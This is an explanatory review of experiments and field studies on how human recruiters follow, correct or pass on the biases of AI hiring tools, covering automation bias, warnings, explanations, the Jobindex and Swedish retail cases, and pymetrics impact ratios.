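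Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, found that AI evaluation discouraged women from applying. In their online experiment, participants prepared a written application and decided whether to submit it. The evaluator was a person, ChatGPT, or one of two combinations of both. Compared with human evaluation alone, AI evaluation alone reduced applications by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. The combinations also discouraged people from applying, so the promise of a human reviewer did not fully reassure them. Women who were least inclined to compete applied least often under AI evaluation, even though the AI rated their applications higher than any other group's.

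Different settings may explain some of this disagreement. Avery and colleagues' applicants wanted a real job in an industry where many women expect prejudice, while Irlenbusch and colleagues' participants were competing for a payment in an experiment. The web developer study also predates ChatGPT, and people's expectations of AI may have changed since.

How biased a tool can be before it does more harm than good depends partly on how it affects who applies. Avery and colleagues combined their two experiments in a simulation. With AI at both stages, women's share of applicants at the 90th percentile of ratings more than doubled, mainly because reviewers rated them differently. Around the middle of the ratings, the increase came entirely from more women applying. When the researchers made the simulated tool steadily less favourable to women, women ended up worse off than without AI only once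 the bias reached about 25%, and then only among the very highest-rated applicants.

That estimate assumes that AI keeps attracting women and that reviewers keep trusting a tool whose scores favour men. If no additional women apply, a much smaller bias would widen the gap. At the reviewers' stage alone, a tool would widen the average gap if it scored men more than 2.9 points above women, because reviewers working without it already score men 2.9 points higher.

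## Why do reviewers follow the AI, and what gets them to correct it?

When people followed the AI in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, they were probably often using its recommendation to choose between equally good candidates. But people also follow wrong advice when there is a right answer, and researchers have not found a dependable way to stop them. Warnings and explanations have made some reviewers check more or overrule the AI more often, but have not reliably helped them tell its wrong recommendations from its right ones.

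### Six possible causes

A recruiter may advance the candidate the AI marked with a green tick for any of several reasons, and the choice alone does not show which. The simplest is that two candidates are equally good, only one place is left, and the recruiter uses the tick to choose between them. If recruiters followed the AI only to break ties, they would stop following it when one candidate was clearly better.

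Reviewers may also anchor on the displayed score. If so, those who rate a candidate before seeing the score should give final ratings further from it than those who see it first.

Reviewers may also follow the AI to save effort. If so, they should open fewer files when the AI is more accurate, and follow it more when they are short of time. Or they may think a machine is more objective than a person, in which case the same advice would influence them less if they believed it came from a colleague. They may also share the AI's preference and follow its advice when it matches their own view, which is called selective adherence.

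Finally, reviewers may defer to the employer who supplied the tool. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, describes pressures to adopt AI ranging from the appeal of small time savings to fear for their professional survival. One recruiter said the company was building AI use into annual objectives. Another put AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager, apparently with little checking. These recruiters tended to play down the AI's influence on their decisions. To test deference, researchers would have to keep the advice the same and vary how strongly the employer endorsed it.

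### When there is a right answer

The five experiments in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* come closest to ruling out tie-breaking. Participants played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at a car company. They judged 16 two-page résumés, one at a time, against a list of criteria that half the applicants met. Some participants also saw the verdict of an earlier screening, which was right about three quarters of the time. The researchers chose at random which résumés received a wrong verdict, so the mistakes did not favour any group.

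The table shows the percentage of right decisions. The last column is a new calculation that applies the pass-through formula to mistakes. A value of 0 means that wrong advice caused no extra mistakes, and 1 means that everyone followed it.

| Participants | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice | Pass-through of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 45 seconds per résumé | 68% | 73% | 58% | 0.16 |
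| Human resources employees, 45 seconds | 68% | 71% | 56% | 0.18 |
| Students, 60 seconds, heatmaps for some | 71% | 78% | 61% | 0.13 |
| Students, no time limit, heatmaps for some | 73% | 77% | 62% | 0.15 |
| Students, bar charts for some | 72% | 77% | 63% | 0.13 |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points, while right advice raised it by 3 to 8. Right advice was three times as common, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. In four of the five experiments, people with advice did no better overall than people without it.

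Tie-breaking cannot fully explain these mistakes, because each applicant either met the criteria or did not. Students with no time limit were misled about as much as those with 60 seconds, which suggests they didn't follow the advice just because they ran out of time and were unsure.

The advice had much less influence here than in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, where pass-through under severe bias was 0.67 to 0.81. The two tasks differ in many ways, including whether participants compared candidates or judged them one by one. Still, we would expect a large difference if participants copied the AI's choice between equal candidates mostly to break ties.

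The first two experiments also provide evidence about trust in machines. Some participants believed the verdicts came from a colleague called Julia Schmid, and others believed they came from software called AI-Hire. The label made little difference, unlike in Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux's French experiment. Both sources were part of the participant's imagined employer, so participants may still have been deferring to the employer.

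Participants who followed wrong advice rated it about as highly as those who followed correct advice. This suggests that they believed the wrong advice rather than following it despite doubts.

### Falling asleep at the wheel

If reviewers follow the AI to save effort, a better AI could lead to worse decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua showed this with a mathematical model and then tested it on professional recruiters.

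In a simplified version of the model, a recruiter gains 1 point for a right decision and loses 0.2 points for the effort of checking an application carefully, which always reveals the right answer. Checking is therefore worth 0.8 points. If the AI is right 75% of the time, trusting it is worth only 0.75, so the recruiter checks everything and makes no mistakes. If the AI is right 85% of the time, trusting it is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops checking and gets 15% of decisions wrong. This is sensible for the recruiter, but the employer, who doesn't do the checking, gets worse decisions with the more accurate AI.

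In the full model, the AI gives a strong or weak signal about each candidate. The recruiter checks a candidate only if the signal leaves enough doubt to make checking worthwhile. A more precise AI leaves less doubt, so the recruiter checks fewer candidates and misses the cases where a strong signal is wrong. Accuracy is perfect when the AI is perfect and when it is useless, because the recruiter then always checks, but it is lower in between.

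Dell’Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters with at least a year's experience. They earned their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. For each of 44 applications for a software engineering job, they decided whether the applicant was good enough at mathematics to interview. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested adults' numeracy, so each decision had an objectively right answer.

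Recruiters were randomly assigned no AI or one of three AIs, which were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. Recruiters judged four applications alone and then eight with their assigned AI, if any, learning after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the next 32 applications, which they judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

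Recruiters also rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. Dell'Acqua combined this rating with whether the decision was right, giving a score from 1 (wrong and extremely confident) to 10 (right and extremely confident). Except in the first column of results, each figure below for recruiters with AI is the average for recruiters without AI plus the paper's estimated effect.

| AI | Followed the AI | Right decisions | Score with confidence | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
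|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75% right | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| 85% right | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Over 99% right | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the 85% AI were less accurate than those with the 75% AI. That conclusion is based on the score that includes confidence, where the difference was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis controlled for). The share of right decisions was almost the same in both groups (p about 0.5). That share matters more to applicants, because they either get an interview or don't.

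The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the worse AI slowed people down, rather than the better AI making them less careful than usual. Recruiters with the worse AI did not clearly open more of each application, so they may have spent the extra time deciding whether to believe the AI.

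Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the AI with 85% accuracy would have done much better alone than with the recruiters, who were right only about 74% of the time when using it. The model assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right, but recruiters working alone in the experiment were right only 72% of the time, so greater effort had less chance of improving on the AI. Collins also quotes Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those without any AI. They actually made slightly more correct decisions, though the difference was not significant.

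The recruiters' instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Collins notes that recruiters with the 85% AI read that it performed "very well" and that the client was "very pleased" with the AI's candidates, while those with the 75% AI read "well" and "pleased". The recruiters may have responded to this praise rather than to the numbers. Many had said that their main goal was to satisfy the client, so deference to the client could explain some of the difference between the groups.

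The results for the nearly perfect AI are also evidence against effort-saving as the main cause. These recruiters could have stopped reading and still collected the full bonus, but they spent almost as long on each application as people without AI and overruled it in 15% of cases. However, they had little reason to hurry, because they had been hired for an hour and the 32 applications took them about ten minutes. A recruiter with thousands of applications to read would save far more time by trusting the software.

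The published figures suggest that recruiters caught about half of the 85% AI's mistakes and overruled about a fifth of its correct recommendations, assuming it was exactly 85% accurate on these applications. The same calculation for the 75% AI implies that recruiters caught 95% of its mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who were wrong 28% of the time without help. The adherence figure for that group may be wrong, or the AI may not have been exactly 75% accurate on these applications.

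More experienced recruiters gained more from the 75% AI than less experienced ones did (3.1 percentage points against 0.4) but less from the nearly perfect AI (10.9 against 16.8). Dell’Acqua did not report whether these differences were statistically significant. He concludes that experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves, which helps only when the AI is often wrong. In the French study, by contrast, people with more screening experience were more likely to follow the algorithm's wrong advice.

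None of these AIs was designed to favour a racial group or gender, so the experiment tests how people rely on imperfect advice rather than biased advice. But it suggests that if a biased tool is right about most candidates and most of its mistakes fall on one group, its good record could make reviewers less likely to question those mistakes.

### Warnings, responsibility and the dashboard

An employer could try to make reviewers more careful without making the AI worse. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested three ways to do this on 93 people at an Austrian university, most of them psychology students. Participants used a dashboard to choose and rank five of ten applicants for head of marketing, then did the same for manager of a psychosocial facility, with up to ten minutes for each.

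The first page showed the AI's assessment of all ten applicants, and participants could click through to each applicant's qualifications. For each job, the researchers planted three errors in the assessment that participants could detect only by reading those qualifications. The AI overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise the Austrian degree title "Magister".

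Participants randomly received one of three sets of instructions. The first only explained how the dashboard worked. The second added that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the assessment. The third added that European data protection law made participants responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. Separately, half the participants saw one overall percentage for each applicant, and the other half saw ratings for education, abilities and personality.

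The warning about errors led participants to check more on some measures. For the marketing job, warned participants opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 for those given basic instructions. For the second job, they spent 32 seconds reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15. Most other measures showed no significant difference. In the published averages for the marketing job, warned participants even spent less time on applicants' main pages (121 seconds, compared with 234).

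The extra checking did not lead to better choices. In the table, a perfect result is 5, and none of the differences between the groups is statistically significant.

| Instructions | Right applicants chosen, marketing job | Right applicants chosen, facility manager |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Notice of responsibility | 4.16 | 4.19 |

Warned participants rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 for those with basic instructions. A warning could therefore make an employer's reviewers more confident while they keep making the same mistakes.

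The notice of responsibility made people feel more responsible but didn't measurably change their checking or their choices. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in an experiment already expect someone to evaluate them, so the notice may have added little. They also cite earlier research in which people did better when they had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer for the result.

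The dashboard's format mattered even less. People who saw a single percentage spent less time on the first page (for the marketing job, 106 seconds against 181), but they did not check significantly less elsewhere or choose worse applicants. This is weak evidence against the idea that a single prominent score is especially hard to resist.

The experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Only about 30 participants received each set of instructions, and the task was too easy to leave much room for improvement. If both overrated applicants were in the dashboard's top five, anyone who copied those five would have chosen only three of the right applicants. Participants with basic instructions averaged more than four, so they must have caught many of the errors without any warning.

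People who looked at more of the detailed information chose better applicants, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. This fits the effort explanation, but careful or capable people may both read more and choose better. When the warning made people read more, their choices did not clearly improve.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having employers plant errors in the software and point them out to reviewers who miss them. They reason that experiencing a failure may change behaviour more than hearing about one.

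In the Joint Research Centre experiment, warning professionals specifically that the AI could lead them to discriminate had no visible effect on how much they relied on it.

### An implicit association test before screening

Some employers use implicit association tests in training to make staff aware of unconscious bias. Wilson and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to take a five-minute test of associations between race and status either before or after choosing candidates.

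Taking the test first seemed to shift choices away from stereotypes. For high-status jobs, preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0 percentage points and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7. For low-status jobs, preference for Asian candidates fell by 12.6 points. The difference in the test's effect between high- and low-status jobs was statistically significant (p = 0.006). But no single comparison was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the 13-point figure is very uncertain.

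Even if the effect is real, it does not show that people became better at resisting the AI, because the 13 points are an average over all conditions, including those without AI. The researchers did not report that taking the test first changed how closely people followed the recommendations. The test may instead have moved everyone's choices in the same direction. That would partly offset the bias of an AI that favoured white candidates for management jobs, but add to the bias of one that favoured Black candidates.

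The test also revealed that the study was about race, which the researchers had otherwise tried to hide. Volunteers may have chosen more carefully because they guessed what the researchers were looking for. The results also cannot show whether the effect would last until the next day or through months of ordinary screening.

### Explanations of the score

Explanations are supposed to help reviewers judge whether a recommendation is sound. In three of the experiments in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, some participants with AI advice also saw the reasons for it. In two, a heatmap coloured the words that most influenced the advice. In the third, bars showed how fully the applicant met each criterion, so participants could notice when the AI had rejected an applicant whose bars were all green.

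Neither kind of explanation significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. Overall accuracy with and without explanations differed by less than 2 percentage points in each experiment. Removing the time limit did not change this, although people then relied somewhat more on correct advice when they had a heatmap.

The bar charts made people more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong, but did not make those decisions significantly more accurate. The researchers suggest that the charts may have helped people spot the AI's mistakes and feel surer about overruling it. But if that had happened often, accuracy should have improved too.

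These experiments used random mistakes, but Schoeffer and colleagues tested explanations on mistakes that followed gender stereotypes. They had 600 people decide whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. The AI was wrong about six biographies, always by calling a female professor a teacher or a male teacher a professor.

Everyone saw the same recommendations, but the explanations differed. One group saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research" and "students", another saw highlighted words associated with gender, including pronouns, and a third saw no explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, at 57% with the job-related words, 58% with the gendered words and 59% with no explanation.

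Participants who saw gendered words overrode the AI more often, and their extra overrides moved people out of stereotypical occupations whether or not the AI had been right about them. This narrowed the difference in error rates between women and men. Participants who saw job-related words overrode the AI least, and the difference widened.

An explanation that looks neutral can therefore make biased advice more persuasive. The AI's recommendations and mistakes were identical, so the job-related words gave participants no good reason to trust it more. A tool that lists only skills and experience but still underrates women could reassure a recruiter in the same way.

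Explanations may work better when reviewers also know what to look for, as Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment suggested.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Employers could also hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. This should reduce anchoring, because the reviewer's first estimate would not start from the AI's score. Reviewers should also rely less on the AI to break ties, because they would already have chosen between equal candidates.

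No hiring experiment published between 2024 and 2026 appears to have tested whether reviewers are less influenced by AI advice that is biased against a group if they make their own decision before seeing it. In some studies, everyone decides first so that researchers can measure how much the advice changes their decisions. These studies can't show whether deciding first reduces the influence of the advice, because they have no comparison group that sees the advice before deciding.

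Kupfer and colleagues describe one earlier hiring study in which some people received an automated ranking before they looked at the candidates and others received it afterwards. Those who received the ranking first were less satisfied with their decisions and felt less capable. These findings are about how people felt, so they do not show whether seeing the candidates first led to better choices.

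In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, recruiters on a Danish job portal produced the most gender-balanced lists when they looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves. Lists were also fairer when recruiters deliberated more. But the recruiters decided for each job whether to use the suggestions, so differences between the jobs could explain these results.

Reviewers who judge applicants before seeing the AI's recommendations have to read every application without its help. An employer could instead ask for these first judgements for only a random sample of applications. This would show how much the AI changes reviewers' choices, but would protect only the applicants in the sample. It would also leave reviewers' own prejudices in place.

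### Which causes the evidence favours

The best explanation for why Wilson and colleagues' volunteers followed the AI so closely is that they used its advice to break ties between equally good candidates. This fits their willingness to follow the AI whichever racial group it favoured, and the finding that people followed advice much less when they could check it against clear criteria. An experiment could test this explanation directly by keeping the AI's bias the same and gradually making one candidate better. If tie-breaking is the main cause, telling reviewers to look for mistakes will do little to reduce the bias, because choosing either of two equally good candidates isn't a mistake.

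The evidence here best fits the explanation that people accept wrong advice because they treat it as information about the candidate and give it some weight, even when they could check for themselves. Tie-breaking does not explain why they accept it. Wrong advice misled people about equally whether it came from a colleague or software, and whether or not it included an explanation. Anchoring could produce this pattern, but so could a reasonable belief that the advice is usually right. In the quality manager experiments, the advice was right 75% of the time, while people working alone were right about 70% of the time, so giving the advice no weight would have meant ignoring useful information. An experiment that compared judging candidates before and after seeing the advice could help separate anchoring from considered trust.

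Reviewers probably follow the AI partly to save effort, especially when there are many applications, but the evidence for this is weaker than the phrase "falling asleep at the wheel" suggests. Recruiters with a nearly perfect AI kept reading, and students with unlimited time still followed wrong advice.

Little evidence supports the idea that reviewers follow the AI because they share its preferences. The evidence is mixed on whether they think machines are more objective. Labeling advice as coming from software made little difference, but participants in Schoeffer and colleagues' study overruled the AI least when its reasons looked neutral.

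Whether reviewers follow the AI out of deference to their employer remains largely untested. Volunteers recruited online have no employer to please, so their behaviour is little evidence either way. The recruiters in *Resume-ing Control*, however, felt pressure from their employers to use AI.

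## Do working recruiters behave as the experiments suggest?

Working recruiters do not seem to copy AI recommendations as closely as Wilson and colleagues' volunteers did, but the evidence comes from only a few workplaces. Recruiters at a Danish job portal contacted a larger share of women than the AI recommended, but managers at a Swedish retailer who received a balanced list from an algorithm passed over many of the candidates with non-European names. Neither employer assigned the AI at random, so its effect is much harder to isolate than in an experiment.

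### A Danish job portal

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers analysed the work of recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Kaya works for Jobindex, and only he had access to the data. For each vacancy, the recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact 15 to 25 suitable people. These people have not applied, so the recruiter decides who hears about the job rather than who gets an interview.

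In 2023, Jobindex introduced an AI that compares the text of a job advertisement with each CV and lists the 100 best matches. Recruiters see this list first, but they can skip it and search the database themselves by keyword, job title, location and other filters. Those who use the list usually search for more people as well.

The study covers 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025, each handled by one recruiter. Recruiters used the list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for the other 21,695. On average, they viewed 106 CVs, opened 24, and contacted 23 people per job.

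Kaya and Bogers measure gender balance with a parity ratio. Of the women whose CVs were online that month, they take the share whom recruiters contacted and divide it by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 is parity, and the parity ratio equals the impact ratio as long as women are the less favoured group. They also calculated the ratio for the people whom the AI listed and for those whose CVs recruiters viewed or opened.

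| Candidates | List skipped | List used, all candidates | From the AI's list | From later searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's 100 recommendations | – | 0.659 | – | – |
| AI's top recommendations | – | 0.710 | – | – |
| Viewed | 0.687 | 0.734 | 0.650 | 0.754 |
| Opened | 0.693 | 0.783 | 0.743 | 0.792 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | 0.854 | 0.791 | 0.876 |

For each job, the "top recommendations" are the AI's highest-ranked candidates, equal in number to the candidates the recruiter contacted. They show what would have happened if Jobindex had contacted people automatically. Across all the jobs, including those where recruiters skipped the list, the top recommendations had a ratio of 0.699, well below the 0.813 that recruiters achieved without the list.

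When recruiters did use the list, the people they took from it had a ratio of 0.791, compared with 0.710 for the AI's top recommendations. Their review therefore closed a little over a quarter of the distance to parity:

(0.791 − 0.710) ÷ (1 − 0.710) = 0.28

The group recruiters took from the list was still less balanced than the group they found without it. The ratio was highest, at 0.876, for people recruiters found by searching after looking at the list.

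### Whether the recruiters corrected the AI

Kaya and Bogers conclude that human oversight can reduce an AI's bias, and that recruiters and AI together are "more than the sum of its parts". They base the second claim on the difference between 0.854 with the list and 0.813 without it, which was statistically significant. (Their text puts this difference at 0.063, but the ratios in their table differ by 0.041.)

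However, the recruiters decided for each job whether to use the list, often according to the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. They may have used it more for jobs that suit more of the women in the database. The AI produced a list for every job, so its recommendations can be used to check this. Its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.699 overall and 0.710 where recruiters used the list, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped it. The AI was the same in both cases, so the jobs probably differed. The implied gap of 0.03 is about three quarters of the difference between the recruiters' own ratios. For the AI's full list of 100, the same calculation gives a gap of almost 0.05, enough to explain the whole difference.

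This estimate is rough because the published ratios are averages over months rather than jobs. But it greatly weakens the claim that looking at the AI's list made recruiters fairer.

The pass-through formula, with parity ratios in place of selection rates, leads to a similar conclusion. Taken at face value, the figures give

(0.854 − 0.813) ÷ (0.710 − 0.813) = −0.40

which would mean that recruiters moved away from the AI's preference for men. If we raise the unaided ratio by 0.03 to allow for the different jobs, pass-through is about −0.1, close to no influence at all. Either result is far from the 0.67 to 0.81 of Wilson and colleagues' volunteers under severe bias.

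The contrast between 0.791 for people from the list and 0.876 for people found later is weaker evidence of the AI's influence than it looks. Suppose a recruiter would have contacted the same 23 people with or without the AI. Some of them would happen to be on the AI's list, and because the AI favours men, that group would have a higher share of men than the rest. The ratio would then be lower for people on the list than for people off it, even though the AI had not affected whom the recruiter contacted.

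Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender from recruiters. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming, consciously or not, for a more diverse shortlist. That is difficult when they cannot see who is a woman, although a career history can contain hints. It seems more likely that recruiters disagreed with the AI's assessment of who was suitable, and that its mistakes had put too many men near the top. Recruiters could see names and photos until September 2021, and the researchers think the AI may have learned to favour men from that period.

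The researchers also argue that closer attention makes recruiters fairer, because the ratio rises from the people recruiters view to those they open and contact. Part of this rise could come from how the study counts people. A recruiter might view 300 CVs for a difficult job and 50 for an easy one, but contact about 20 people for each. The difficult job then has six times as much weight among the people viewed, but equal weight among those contacted. If the difficult jobs are in fields with few women, the ratio will rise between the two stages even if recruiters have no preference.

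Missing information about gender is a smaller problem. About 41% of the CVs in the database included a self-reported gender. The researchers inferred gender from first names for another 36% and could not classify the remaining 23%. In a test, the name method was about 99% accurate when it assigned a gender. The main patterns also held when the researchers used only self-reported genders.

The ratio does not account for qualifications, since it compares the people contacted with everyone in the database. If many of the vacancies are for electricians, recruiters will contact more men even if they are fair. But a separate analysis compared people only within the same job category, and men were still more likely to be contacted in 74 of 87 categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where most of the CVs belong to women. It was 1.39 for executives and board members.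 These categories are broad, and the researchers did not report the results separately for jobs with and without the list.

The ratio for jobs where recruiters used the list rose over the 27 months, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters were learning the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But the AI's top recommendations also became more balanced even though Jobindex never retrained it, so the people in the database had probably changed. That change could have raised the recruiters' ratio too.

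Nobody recorded who was hired, but about 15% of the people contacted responded positively, 14% responded negatively and the rest did not reply. More balanced shortlists did not receive fewer positive responses, so there is no sign that recruiters passed over suitable candidates for balance.

### A Swedish retailer

Bursell and Roumbanis (2024), in *After the algorithms*, studied one of Sweden's largest food retail companies as it moved from traditional to algorithmic recruitment. They used its employment records and job applications to compare the results of the two processes. The company wanted a more diverse staff, but algorithmic recruitment reduced diversity, mainly because of how managers responded to the algorithm rather than bias in the algorithm.

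Moa Bursell explained the process in Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*. Applicants, mostly for checkout and warehouse jobs, answered questions about the mandatory requirements and took a personality test. Some also took a problem-solving test. An algorithm calculated how well each person met the requirements and listed the qualified ones for the recruiting managers.

Applicants with non-European names did as well on the tests as everyone else, and the list included them in proportion to their numbers. The managers then rejected a disproportionate number of these applicants, but invited women to interviews in proportion to their numbers on the list.

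Automation bias would not produce this result, because managers who accepted the list unchanged would have kept its balance. Algorithm aversion does not fully explain it either, because the same company's managers had produced more diversity when they controlled the whole process.

Bursell and Roumbanis call the managers' responses to the automated process "meta-algorithmic judgment". Their figures cannot show what the managers were thinking. Bursell suggests that managers may have had their own ways of creating diversity under the old process, even if these were not the most meritocratic. Alternatively, the algorithm may have already determined who was qualified, so managers chose from the list by how well people seemed to fit in. Nobody has tested this explanation. It would resemble the tie-breaking in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, with the manager's preference in place of the AI's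 recommendation.

The company did not assign jobs to the two processes at random. Different shops or kinds of vacancy may have switched at different times, which could account for some of the change in diversity. Such differences are less likely to explain the shift from a balanced list to unbalanced interviews, because it happened within the new process.

Most of the experiments measure how much of an AI's bias remains after a person reviews its recommendations. At the Swedish company, the algorithm treated the groups equally and the bias appeared during the review, so an audit of the algorithm alone would have found nothing wrong.

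### How working conditions differ from the experiments

Wilson and colleagues' experiment and the Jobindex study had very different levels of pass-through, but they also differed in almost everything that might affect it.

| Condition | Wilson and colleagues' experiment | Jobindex |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Paid volunteers | Staff recruiters |
| Decision | Choose three of five people | Contact 15 to 25 people from a large database |
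| Time | Up to four minutes per slate | No fixed limit, but less in busy periods |
| Use of the AI | Researchers decided | Recruiters decided for each job |
| Group membership | Obvious from names and clubs | Names, photos and gender hidden |
| Consequences for the reviewer | None | Can see how many candidates respond well |
| Impact ratio of the AI's recommendations | About 0.3 with moderate bias, 0 with severe bias | About 0.7 |

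The freedom to look elsewhere is probably one of the most important differences. A volunteer who disagreed with the AI had to choose from the same few people, while a Jobindex recruiter who disliked the list could search the whole database. The published ratios imply that when recruiters used the list, only about a quarter of the people they contacted (about six out of 23) came from it. Their own searches therefore diluted any bias they accepted from the AI. A recruiter who receives only a vendor's shortlist is closer to the volunteer's position.

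Recruiters who cannot tell which candidates belong to a group cannot easily discriminate against it, but they also cannot deliberately correct an AI that does. This may help explain why review improved the balance at Jobindex and worsened it in Sweden, where the managers received candidates' names. The two studies also looked at different groups, and the Swedish managers treated women proportionately.

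A candidate's background and wording can count against them, as well as their name. Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, asked 142 people in Europe to choose one or three candidates for each of ten jobs from a ranked list of ten or 20. Participants shortlisted 18% of the candidates with non-European names who had studied and worked in Europe, and 17% of those with European names. They shortlisted only 12% of the non-European candidates who had foreign employers and degrees and who described their experience in less common terms. The researchers had designed the groups to be equally suitable, but the unusual wording seems to have made these candidates look weaker, and hiding their names would not have fixed that.

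In the same experiment, some ordinary features of recruitment software made people rely more on its ranking. When participants had to click to see a candidate's full details, 22% of the people they chose came from the bottom half of the list, compared with 27% when the details were already visible. They also chose fewer people from the bottom half when the candidates differed more in how well they suited the job (18%, compared with 31%), but we would expect this from anyone using a useful ranking sensibly. Telling participants that an AI had selected the candidates made no clear difference.

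One discriminatory ranking placed a European candidate next 80% of the time. Fabris and colleagues' results convert to impact ratios for non-European candidates of 0.78 with this ranking, 0.88 with a ranking by suitability and 0.99 with one that promoted non-European candidates. The discriminatory ranking's ratio was 0.59 in cases where participants chose mostly from the top of the list and 0.96 in cases where they read further down. The researchers sorted the cases into these two groups afterwards, so other differences between the jobs may have contributed. But a recruiter with 200 applications and a deadline is probably more like the participants who stayed near the top.

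The stakes and the employer's policy can make reviewers less likely to choose the candidate an AI ranks first. Uta Wilkens, Immanuel Lutzeyer and colleagues had 139 people with human resources experience make 278 hiring decisions with a simulated AI, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Publication in IJHRM*. They found that a reliable AI tool was not enough by itself to increase diversity. ZME Science's *Can AI help us reduce hiring bias?* reports that the AI ranked five qualified candidates for each of two jobs, chief radiologist and medical technical assistant. It put a man first and an almost equally qualified woman second.

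The odds of choosing a woman were 154% higher when the AI gave explanations related to diversity, 308% higher when the employer had diversity guidelines, and 437% higher for the chief radiologist's job than for the assistant's. Odds are the chance of choosing a woman divided by the chance of choosing a man, and these increases look larger than the changes in the share of people choosing a woman. If 20% would otherwise have chosen a woman, the three increases would raise that share to about 39%, 51% and 57%.

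The guidelines provide some evidence on deference to employers, which experiments with online volunteers lack. When the employer's wishes were clear, people seem to have followed them even though the AI had ranked a man first. The guidelines contained no instruction to trust or distrust the AI, so the result does not show how recruiters would respond to an employer that promotes its software. The effect of the stakes is also uncertain, because the two jobs differed in more than importance. And as in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people could depart from the AI's ranking and still choose someone almost equally qualified.

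The field data provide little evidence about the effect of experience. At Jobindex, differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance, which Kaya and Bogers think is because everyone uses the same search system. Experience is therefore unlikely to have made some recruiters much fairer than others, but the figure does not show whether experienced recruiters relied less on the AI.

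Time pressure could matter more. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job during busy periods, and the researchers suggest that this explains why gender balance varied from month to month. This is a guess, because they did not compare gender balance with workload. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time on each application when they had a more accurate AI, but they were under no such pressure.

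### How biased the tools in use are

Volunteers can pass on a severe bias only if the tool they are given is severely biased. The best data on tools that employers have used come from Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained the vendor pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover about 3.4 million people who applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game play of at least 50 of the client's current employees from that of other people in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, it recommended 58% of applications. Before clients used any model, pymetrics tried to remove bias from it.

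When the researchers pooled all the positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people, an impact ratio of 0.90. But pooling can hide unequal treatment. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the average looks fair. US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job, so the researchers calculated a ratio for every position with enough applicants who had stated their race.

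| Occupation | Average ratio, Black applicants | Average ratio, Asian applicants | Positions with adverse impact on Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.94 | 0.87 | 3% |
| Management | 0.87 | 0.90 | 15% |
| Business and finance | 0.83 | 0.88 | 14% |
| Office and administration | 0.83 | 0.81 | 7% |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 0.85 | 17% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.65 | 0.79 | 25% |
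| **All positions** | **0.84** | **0.87** | **11%** |

A position counts in the last column if its ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. The architecture and engineering figure for Black applicants comes from only eight positions. Across all positions, 5% had an adverse impact on Asian applicants. If the models for the affected positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most favoured group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

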